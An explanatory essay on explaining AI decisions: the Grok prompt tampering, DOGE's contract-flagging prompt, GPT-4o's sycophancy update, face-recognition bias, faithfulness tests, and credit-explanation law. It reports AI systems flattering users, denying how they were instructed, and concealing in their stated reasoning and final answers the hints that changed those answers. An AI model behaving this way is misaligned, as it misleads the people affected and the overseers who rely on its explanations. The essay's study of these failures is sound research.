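On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in the article, somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

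Outsiders couldn't tell whether Grok's training or its instructions were the cause. The sudden start suggested a prompt edit, since an operator can edit a prompt in seconds, while retraining takes much longer. Asking Grok didn't reveal the edit. According to eWeek, it replied that it had not been programmed to promote such ideas.

Anyone with a record of the prompt before and after 3:15 could find the cause without studying Grok's weights. But the weights do matter to why Grok applied an instruction about a political topic to baseball, when another model might have applied it only to questions about South Africa. Research on how Grok balances its prompt against a user's question could help explain this, if the researchers had the altered prompt.

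xAI's account is also less complete than the record of the Williams case. The company investigated itself, and its statement didn't name the person who made the change or give a reason for it. It did admit that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", in words that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. IT-Online reports that xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review future changes. This lets outsiders look for a suspicious instruction, as long as the published prompt is the one that Grok actually uses.

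### The first 10,000 characters

In the next case, the prompt worked more or less as its author intended. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Musk, helped review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to military veterans. A DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program that used OpenAI's models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

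ProPublica obtained the code and the prompts, and in June 2025 published an analysis of them with comments from experts on AI and government purchasing. The program worked in two passes. The model first extracted details such as a contract's value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable". In both passes, the program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words.

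The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. It sometimes worked from an outdated version of a contract or picked out an irrelevant number, even though the correct values were in a public database. The prompt called for cancelling anything that didn't directly support patient care, but didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant "necessary". The model therefore flagged internet services for the department's offices as too remote from patients.

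One contract shows how the causes combined. It covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model entered "not found" for every detail of the contract but still flagged it, citing a lack of evidence of direct clinical support. The contract did contain such evidence, since it describes the lifts as critical safety devices.

Experts traced at least some of the errors to older OpenAI models that couldn't handle complex tasks, according to Truthout, which republished ProPublica's main story. Lavingia said he had to use a model for which the department already had a contract. Interpretability research might explain why that model repeated the figure of $34 million, or why it treated missing information as a reason to cancel. A better model would probably have made fewer such mistakes. But even a better model could not have used pages the program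 never gave it, and it would still have had to guess what "necessary" meant.

The prompt's history helps explain the model's mistakes, and it would not appear in the weights or in a log of one run. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one set of instructions probably dated from when a colleague had complained that the program wasn't aggressive enough. Since people had corrected the prompt only for missed contracts, it is unsurprising that the model erred by flagging too many.

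Flagging a contract did not by itself cancel it. The department cancelled about 600 contracts, and Lavingia said he knew other people would check his list. In a later ProPublica article, he said he would never recommend that anybody run his code and do what it says. But the checks were also limited. An internal email from before the AI analysis gave staff 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours. To explain why the department cancelled a particular contract, an investigator would need to know what the staff wrote in those 255 characters and who read it.

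### When the cause is in the weights

The investigators in these cases had much better access to records than to model weights. Williams's lawyers obtained emails and sworn testimony, but King couldn't examine the matching programs, whose designs are trade secrets. ProPublica had Lavingia's code, but not OpenAI's models. People tend to find causes in the parts of a system they can inspect, so published cases probably make causes outside the model look more common than they are. Faults in the weights are also easier to overlook, because a biased refusal looks like any other refusal.

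Some incidents did begin in training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said it had combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

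Server logs could not have explained why GPT-4o had become more flattering, because the software was running the new weights correctly. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then went back to the earlier model. It found the cause by comparing what had changed in training with what had changed in the model's behaviour, not by tracing the model's internal computation. That comparison explains why the model had become more flattering in general, but it can't show whether a particular user who got praise for a bad business plan would have got it from the old model too. To find out, somebody would have to give the same conversation to both versions many times and compare the answers.

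Face recognition has a longer-standing problem of this kind. In tests published in December 2019, NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups of people by factors of ten to more than a hundred. The ACLU quotes NIST's finding that the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The differences varied widely between algorithms, and the software tested is now at least seven years old, so these results don't show how large the differences are in current products.

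In a study published the same year, King and his colleague Kevin Bowyer found one way such a difference can arise. The software they tested gave African Americans higher similarity scores than white people, whether two photographs showed the same person or different people. With a single threshold for everybody, it therefore wrongly matched photographs of different African Americans more often. If the false-match rate rises from one in a million to ten in a million, the expected number of false matches in a search of 10 million faces rises from ten to 100.

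The difference in scores comes from the model, but its effect on a search depends partly on settings. In Williams's case, it can't have made the list longer, because the list had 243 entries whatever the scores were, but it could have affected the order. If the thief's photograph was in the database and the network didn't separate Black men's faces well, the network may have ranked him below several men who only resembled him, though nobody has shown that this happened.

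An account of the network's internals could be most valuable for explaining why the gap between groups exists. Tests can measure the gap, and a stricter threshold can reduce its effects, but King and Bowyer could not establish its cause in their later work. They found that darker skin went together with more false matches, but could not show that skin tone alone caused them. Developers who don't know the cause can retrain a network on different photographs and measure the gap again, but they can't be sure beforehand that the change will help.

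## Can a decision be explained truthfully from outside the model?

Investigators often have to explain an output without access to the model that produced it, as in the Williams case and the review of government contracts. They can estimate how much each input contributed to the output, mark the parts of a face that affected a match, or read the reasons an LLM writes. These explanations can look convincing and still be false, so researchers have developed tests of faithfulness.

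### Shares of the credit

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an imaginary applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to her risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each regardless of her other problems.

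| Problem | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this problem is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley values split the joint effect equally. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed that a refusal letter give the two largest shares as its reasons, which here would be missed payments and inquiries. A lender that corrected one problem at a time would name the credit history and the use of credit. Both columns are correct, but if the credit bureau had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the letter based on Shapley values would give her no reason to check it. The second method can also miss problems that matter. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both get a zero.

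Krishna, Han and colleagues had already given such conflicts a name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). One might hope to settle them by testing which explanation is more faithful, but the tests disagree too. Three common ones are

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the chosen facts)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the chosen facts)

infidelity = average of (change predicted by the shares − actual change)²

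where s(x) is the model's score for the output, such as the probability of "refuse". A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, high comprehensiveness and low infidelity.

Suppose an LLM gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95 for a file that mentions arrears, debts and irregular income. The probability falls to 0.75 if only the arrears are kept and to 0.50 if only the debts are kept. It falls to 0.85 if the arrears are removed and to 0.78 if the debts are removed. "Arrears" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only the arrears lowers the probability less (0.20 against 0.45). "Debts" is better by comprehensiveness, because removing the debts lowers it more (0.17 against 0.10). Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

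They trace the problem to the explanations. Given as the reason for a refusal, the word "arrears" could mean that arrears alone would probably have led to a refusal, or that a refusal would have been less likely without them. Each claim is true or false once somebody spells it out. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form and found that all of them compare the model's scores on the original input and on changed ones. None of the tests examines the calculation in between, so a high mark on any of them is evidence about how the model behaves, not about how it calculates its scores.

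Even when the size of an input's share is not in dispute, the share may not show how changing that input would affect the output. If a model's only input is income, its average risk is 0.20 and an applicant's risk is 0.37, then income's share must be 0.17, because the average and the shares have to add up to the output. In one such model, a slightly higher income lowers the applicant's risk to 0.33. In another, training has left an odd bump in that range, and the same rise in income increases the risk to 0.40. Since the share is 0.17 in both models, the applicant can't learn from it whether earning a little more would help.

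Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions: the shares add up to the output, and the shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate shares. If the model can be any function from a rich enough class, such as neural networks, these shares can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to changes near the input. The result doesn't rule out attribution for simple models, such as one that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In that model, the share reveals the direction of the effect to anyone who knows the average input. A tester who can run the model with the higher income gets the answer directly, whatever the type of model.

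### Maps of a face match

Explanations of face matches usually take the form of saliency maps. Lu and colleagues make such maps for a pair of photographs without looking inside the network. Their method, CorrRISE, works as follows:

1. A program places ten black squares, each 30 pixels wide, at random positions on the first photograph, which measures 112 by 112 pixels.
2. The network computes an embedding for the covered photograph, and the program records its cosine similarity to the second photograph, which stays uncovered.
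3. The program repeats this with 1,000 different random masks.
4. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility (1 if visible, 0 if covered) and the similarity across all 1,000 runs.

If the similarity averages 0.52 when a pixel on the nose is visible and 0.41 when a square covers it, the correlation is positive and the map marks the nose as similar. A negative correlation marks a region as dissimilar. The program then covers the second photograph instead and makes a map for that one. It never covers both at once, because a network can mistake two masked faces for the same person.

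A map could look plausible just by highlighting the middle of every face. To check for this, Lu and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers and ran CorrRISE again. The maps became meaningless, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

They also measured how well the maps identify the pixels that matter. The deletion test covers more and more pixels, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the network's accuracy falls. The insertion test starts with blank images and adds the most important pixels first. Each result is the area under the accuracy curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. These are the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, in per cent.

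| Method | Same person: deletion | Same person: insertion | Different people: deletion | Different people: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.00 | 68.90 | not tested | not tested |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |

Grad-CAM and FGGB trace gradients back through the network's layers, while xFace and CorrRISE only cover parts of the image and measure the score. For photographs of the same person, the outside methods did at least as well, though CorrRISE's lead over xFace on insertion is negligible. For photographs of different people, FGGB was far better on deletion. Lu and colleagues explain that two different faces have low similarity to begin with, so covering part of one hardly changes it. They improved CorrRISE by also testing images that combine parts of both faces. This raised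 its insertion score to 93.60, but its deletion score was still 63.65. Access to the network's internals therefore seems to help most in explaining why two faces did not match.

These are averages over many pairs, but a suspect needs a correct map for one particular pair. For one probe image and its top candidate, CorrRISE and xFace highlighted the nose and beard, FGGB the nose, and another gradient method the eyebrows. The black squares can also cover up to 72% of the photograph, which makes it very different from an ordinary face, so some of the change in the score may be due to the squares themselves rather than the loss of the features they hide.

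A more specific claim is easier to check. *Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) divides the face into 13 or 30 named areas, such as the nose or the left eye. Its software removes an area from both photographs, recomputes the cosine and treats any fall as that area's contribution to the similarity. An LLM then puts the contributions into words. Anyone with access to the face-recognition software can verify a sentence about the nose by removing the nose and comparing the scores. The sentence's meaning still depends on the procedure, because removing the nose from both faces leaves the same gap in both images, which Lu and colleagues avoid.

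### Sentences about a face match

VerLM, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, compares two face photographs and writes whether they show the same person and why. Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) write in *VerLM* that the system "explicitly explains the rationale behind its decisions". Whether that is true depends on what the written explanation is based on.

VerLM feeds each photograph into a face-recognition network and converts the resulting embeddings into a form that the LLM GPT-2 can use as input. The text GPT-2 writes therefore depends on the embeddings, unlike text from a chatbot that is given only the two photographs.

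VerLM learned to explain face comparisons by imitating paragraphs written by another model, Llama 3.2. Hannan and colleagues trained it on 79,771 pairs of photographs, 7,689 of which showed the same person. For each pair, Llama described each face separately, then received both descriptions and the correct answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why the faces did or did not match. Llama had no access to the face-recognition network's embeddings or similarity score, so its paragraphs give reasons that suit the correct answer but contain no information about what led the network to a result.

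Some of the paragraphs don't compare the faces. For one pair of photographs of a woman, Llama wrote that the minor difference was "in the level of detail regarding facial hair", which is a difference between its two descriptions.

Hannan and colleagues scored VerLM by how closely its text resembled Llama's. On BERTScore, which compares meanings and has a maximum of 1, VerLM reached 0.904 for short explanations, compared with 0.888 for a simpler design. The score would be just as high if the network had matched the faces by their lighting and VerLM had written about their eyebrows, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the network's decision. Hannan and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work.

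One of their published examples shows why it's needed. VerLM wrote that both people had dark brown hair and a defined jawline, then gave hair colour and facial structure as reasons they were different people. Llama's paragraph about the same pair had cited hairstyle and eye colour.

VerLM's sentences are best understood as descriptions of the photographs, written from embeddings. Some may match what the network relied on, but the training doesn't reward this. The last stage of training also changes the face-recognition network, so the text comes from slightly different embeddings than the original software would use. A tester could check a sentence about eyebrows, for example, by editing them in a photograph and seeing whether the verdict changes.

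### Reasons an LLM writes

Many current LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is the most readable explanation an LLM offers, and it can be false in ways that a saliency map can't. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

- The model has effectively settled on its answer already, and the text is a justification after the fact.
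- The model needs the extra computation that writing more tokens allows, but the words don't reflect that computation.
- The wording carries hidden information that affects the answer and that a human reader can't see.

Hint experiments test whether a model's stated reasoning justifies its answer after the fact. In the best-known one, described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. They also found that when training increased a model's use of hints, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

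Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
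|---|---|
| The model had supposedly chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' overall rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

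The measured rate depends heavily on the definition. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to three LLM judges. This gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for Claude, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9%. A reasoning text that mentions the professor but falsely presents the answer as independently reached would pass a keyword search. Keyword searches can also miss acknowledgments. For medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) treats its keyword-based rates as lower bounds because a model can acknowledge a hint in subtle words.

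Young's most worrying result for someone affected by a decision is that the final answers, the part users normally see, mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning texts did. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan applicant who received only the LLM's final explanation could miss a cause that appeared openly in the hidden reasoning.

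Developers' own reports on newer models, which Davies and Bearman reviewed up to mid-October 2026, are mixed. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios, could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and was much better at controlling what its reasoning revealed. Being able to control the text doesn't prove that the model uses this ability to mislead. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and the companies' measures differ too much to compare directly.

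### Do stated reasons predict anything?

Hint experiments also become less informative as models improve, because newer models are less likely to follow a misleading hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanations help people predict what it will do in similar cases, as faithful explanations should.

They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. A second model then had to guess the first one's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

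gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 of the 30 possible percentage points, or about 27%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Some models answered the same question differently on different runs, which accounts for some of the shortfall from 100%, but not most of it. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 78%.

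The explanations therefore contain real information about the models' behaviour. But 5–15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

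Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations improved prediction by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the substitutes did, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes still achieved about nine tenths of the gain, so most of an explanation's usefulness for prediction could come from a sensible guess about the case. A refused applicant can't tell whether the reasons she receives are ones that only the model could have supplied.

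### Running the system again

A tester can check any of these explanations without having to trust it. If an LLM writes that it refused a loan because of irregular income, the tester can replace the irregular payments with steady ones and run the system again. This tests the claim directly, and it works equally well whether the claim came from SHAP, the LLM or a member of staff.

The LLM can also propose the test. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model blank out the words it considers important, then feeds the shortened sentence back in to see whether the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the share of models' edits that reversed their answers as intended rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Young found almost no relation between a model's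 size and its disclosure of hints, so being good at one kind of self-explanation doesn't imply being good at another. Large models may just be better at writing edits that work. A successful edit shows that the change was enough to reverse the answer, but not that the edited words were the reason for the original answer.

Random sampling makes the test more expensive. Suppose the original application leads to refusal in 45% of runs, and the version with steady income in 35%. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference, its typical random error, is

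√( 0.45 × 0.55 / n + 0.35 × 0.65 / n )

This is about 7 percentage points for 100 runs, so a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. For 1,000 runs, it is about 2 points, so a 10-point difference is convincing. As with any repeated run, the tester also needs the recorded prompt and the same model version and settings.

### Which claims need the internals

Whether an explanation requires access to the model depends on what exactly it claims.

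| Claim | What could show that it is false | Does the tester need the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded income of 2,600 would have led to approval | Running the system with that income | No |
| Income accounts for 40% of the score | Repeating the calculation with the same method and comparison values | No, if the tester can run the model often enough |
| The photographs would not have matched with the nose covered | Covering the nose and comparing the new score with the threshold | No |
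| The written reasoning determined the answer | Shortening it or inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changes | No, but the tester must be able to read and edit the full reasoning |
| The model inferred the applicant's sex from her purchases and used it | Finding where the model represents sex, changing that and observing the output | Yes |
| The model compared debts with income by dividing one by the other | Checking the intermediate values inside the network | Yes |

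Someone who can run the model can test claims about what an output depends on without examining the model's internals. They can be more certain of the result than of most attribution graphs, which leave part of the computation unexplained. Internals are needed to establish how the model reached the output. Outside tests can make a particular route more or less plausible, but different routes can give the same answers on every case anyone tries, as with the two ways of comparing debts and income.

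Claims that something played *no* part in a decision are harder to verify. A tester can change the applicant's recorded sex and find no effect, then change details that may hint at it, such as her first name, job title and purchases. But just 20 yes-or-no details give 1,048,576 possible versions of the file, and an effect may appear in only a few of them. Researchers who can see inside the model might find where it represents sex and test that directly, which would cover many versions at once. They could still miss a second representation elsewhere in the network, so neither approach can prove that her sex was irrelevant.

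Outside tests also don't explain why a model came to depend on something. A tester with Rank One's software could brighten the still and run the search again to see whether the shadow on the thief's face helped put Robert Williams ninth on the list. But somebody would have to examine the network's internals to find out what produced that effect.

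## Do explanations help the people affected, and what does the law require?

An applicant who is refused a loan usually can't rerun the lender's system to check an explanation. She depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her and on being able to use it. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs to be able to challenge the decision and have it reversed, which is called contestability.

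### An explanation of the wrong score

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that rates people's creditworthiness, found her credit standing too low. The woman, identified in the court papers as CK, tried to find out how the company had assessed her. It gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

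Even a perfect explanation of how that score was calculated would not have explained the refusal, because the phone operator had acted on a different result.

In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The ruling became final, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing it refused to act because it considered that the company had told CK enough, although she had been told nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. So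 that she could check this information, the company was also to give her the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

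The words "actually applied" resolve the problem of the two scores. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it sent to the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. If two calculations had given different results, the company had to explain the difference. The GDPR therefore requires an explanation to be clear and to describe the calculation that was actually used.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is harder. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could give false information undetected. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it left the Vienna court to decide the dispute (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A company can't refuse all information by citing trade secrets. It must give the part it considers secret to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference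 agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, welcomes this as a first step, since credit agencies had long refused to disclose how they weigh people's data, but notes that consumers still can't demand the weighting directly. CK could receive a short, plain explanation and have to trust a judge's word that it was true.

The CJEU also separated the right to an explanation from the right to see one's own data and check that they are correct. For some applicants, the second right is more useful. If a text-recognition program misread an income of 2,800 as 2,300, a correct explanation of the procedure might not include either number, but a copy of the stored data would show the mistake.

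### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary from CDBF, the CJEU has ruled that a company that produces a credit score can itself be making an automated decision. But if a member of the lender's staff actually weighs up the file and decides, the lender can argue that the right doesn't apply.

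*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision ..." and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A human may have made the decision, but it must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

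Article 86 comes closer to operational explainability than any other EU provision. If the LLM approved a loan and a debt rule overrode it, the lender would have to say so to describe the AI system's role truthfully. CDBF suggests that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling may guide courts on how much detail Article 86 requires.

It isn't clear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays three sections of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the list. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date did not move.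 On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system in the legal sense until December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk systems, which already exists.

The other objection could last longer. Under the amended transitional rules, if a high-risk system was in service before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that started using its system in 2026 and leaves the design alone could claim to be exempt for years. Operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

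BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge errors or discrimination if they don't know why a system refused them. In *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*, it criticizes the delay because consumers may deal with credit-scoring systems for several more years without the expected protections. Refused applicants can't count on Article 86 until a court settles how the delay affects it.

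### Credit law in Europe and the United States

Someone who applies for an ordinary consumer loan in the EU may not need Article 86. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, provides a separate right to an explanation. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a member of staff to step in. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

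Górski bases his case for justifying decisions on this right. It is broader than the GDPR's in one way, because it also covers assessments that are only partly automated. But the directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, and each country has to turn it into national law.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repayment. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor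 counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, issued guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complicated or opaque to understand. The agency withdrew this interpretation in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Act and the regulation didn't change, so a lender that uses an LLM still has to give accurate reasons.

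| Law | What the lender has to explain | Which object this is |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | One result, such as a credit score, and how the deployed system reached it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | The decision of the deployed system |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The creditworthiness assessment, the logic of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | One result and its part in the decision |
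| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for the refusal | The decision of the deployed system |

None of these rights entitles an applicant to an explanation of a model's architecture or weights. The weights can still matter indirectly, because if an LLM's answer led to the refusal, the lender has to find out which facts produced that answer before it can name them truthfully. The LLM's own written reasons would be a risky source, so the lender would do better to test the LLM with altered applications.

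The laws also differ in how easily the applicant could discover that her bank statement was misread. An American letter could give "income" as the reason without stating the figure of 2,300. She would know which factor to ask about, but could easily conclude that she earned too little. In the EU, she could request the stored figure under the GDPR.

Suspects have weaker rights than borrowers. The GDPR doesn't apply to criminal investigations, which a separate EU directive covers, and neither does American credit law. Article 86 could cover a face search by police in the EU, because the list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, but the article allows exceptions under EU and national law. Robert Williams's lawyers learned through a lawsuit how the Michigan search had worked.

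### Grounds for reversing a decision

Even an applicant who receives a correct explanation may not be able to use it to overturn the refusal. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to say exactly what she would have to show. They compare three decisions about the same person:

d\* = y

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

For a loan, 1 means approval and 0 refusal. The first decision is the ideal one, where y is 1 if the applicant would repay. Nobody can know this in advance, so the second is to approve her if p(x), the true probability of repayment for someone with her details, exceeds the threshold τ. The third is the decision she actually gets, which depends on the model's estimate p̂ and on x̃, her details as the lender recorded them.

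A lender that uses a threshold accepts that its decisions will sometimes not match what happens later, since an applicant with excellent finances may lose her job and default. But it has no reason to defend a decision in which the model or the data misjudged an applicant by the lender's own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately rely on that standard because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court.

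They then ask whether standard explanations can reveal such a departure. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a repayment probability above 80%. Its model gives an applicant 79%, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that €10 more a month would have raised this to 81%. She objects that €10 can't make a difference, so the lender should treat both cases alike. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it might be the hypothetical approval rather than her refusal. The lender could then treat the cases alike by refusing both.

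Feature attributions have a similar weakness. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If larger loans really are harder to repay and the approximation is close enough, some of the model's estimates near her case must be wrong. But correcting them might not change the decision. The model might estimate a 65% chance of repayment for people like her when the true figure is 60%, and both are below the threshold for approval.

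Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such conflicts between an explanation and common sense reveal a model error somewhere near the applicant's case. They also give examples in which the decision about her is still correct. Most models have errors somewhere, so a conflict is weak evidence that her decision is wrong. Common sense can also be wrong. A lender can have good grounds to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

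The proofs cover three explanation methods. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the results to hold for others, including mechanistic interpretability, but don't prove it. They also leave out ethical grounds for a challenge, where explanations can be more powerful. If a counterfactual shows that a woman would have got the loan had the form recorded her as a man, that is direct evidence that her sex affected the decision to refuse her, and she doesn't have to show that the model misjudged her chance of repaying.

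### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models, the group that Rudin calls the Rashomon set. Such models can differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and still disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender repeats its training procedure 100 times, and 70 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general, the chance that the procedure produces a model that is wrong about her is at least

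θ = min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

assuming that her recorded details are correct. The lender picked one of these models without any reason to think it better than the rest.

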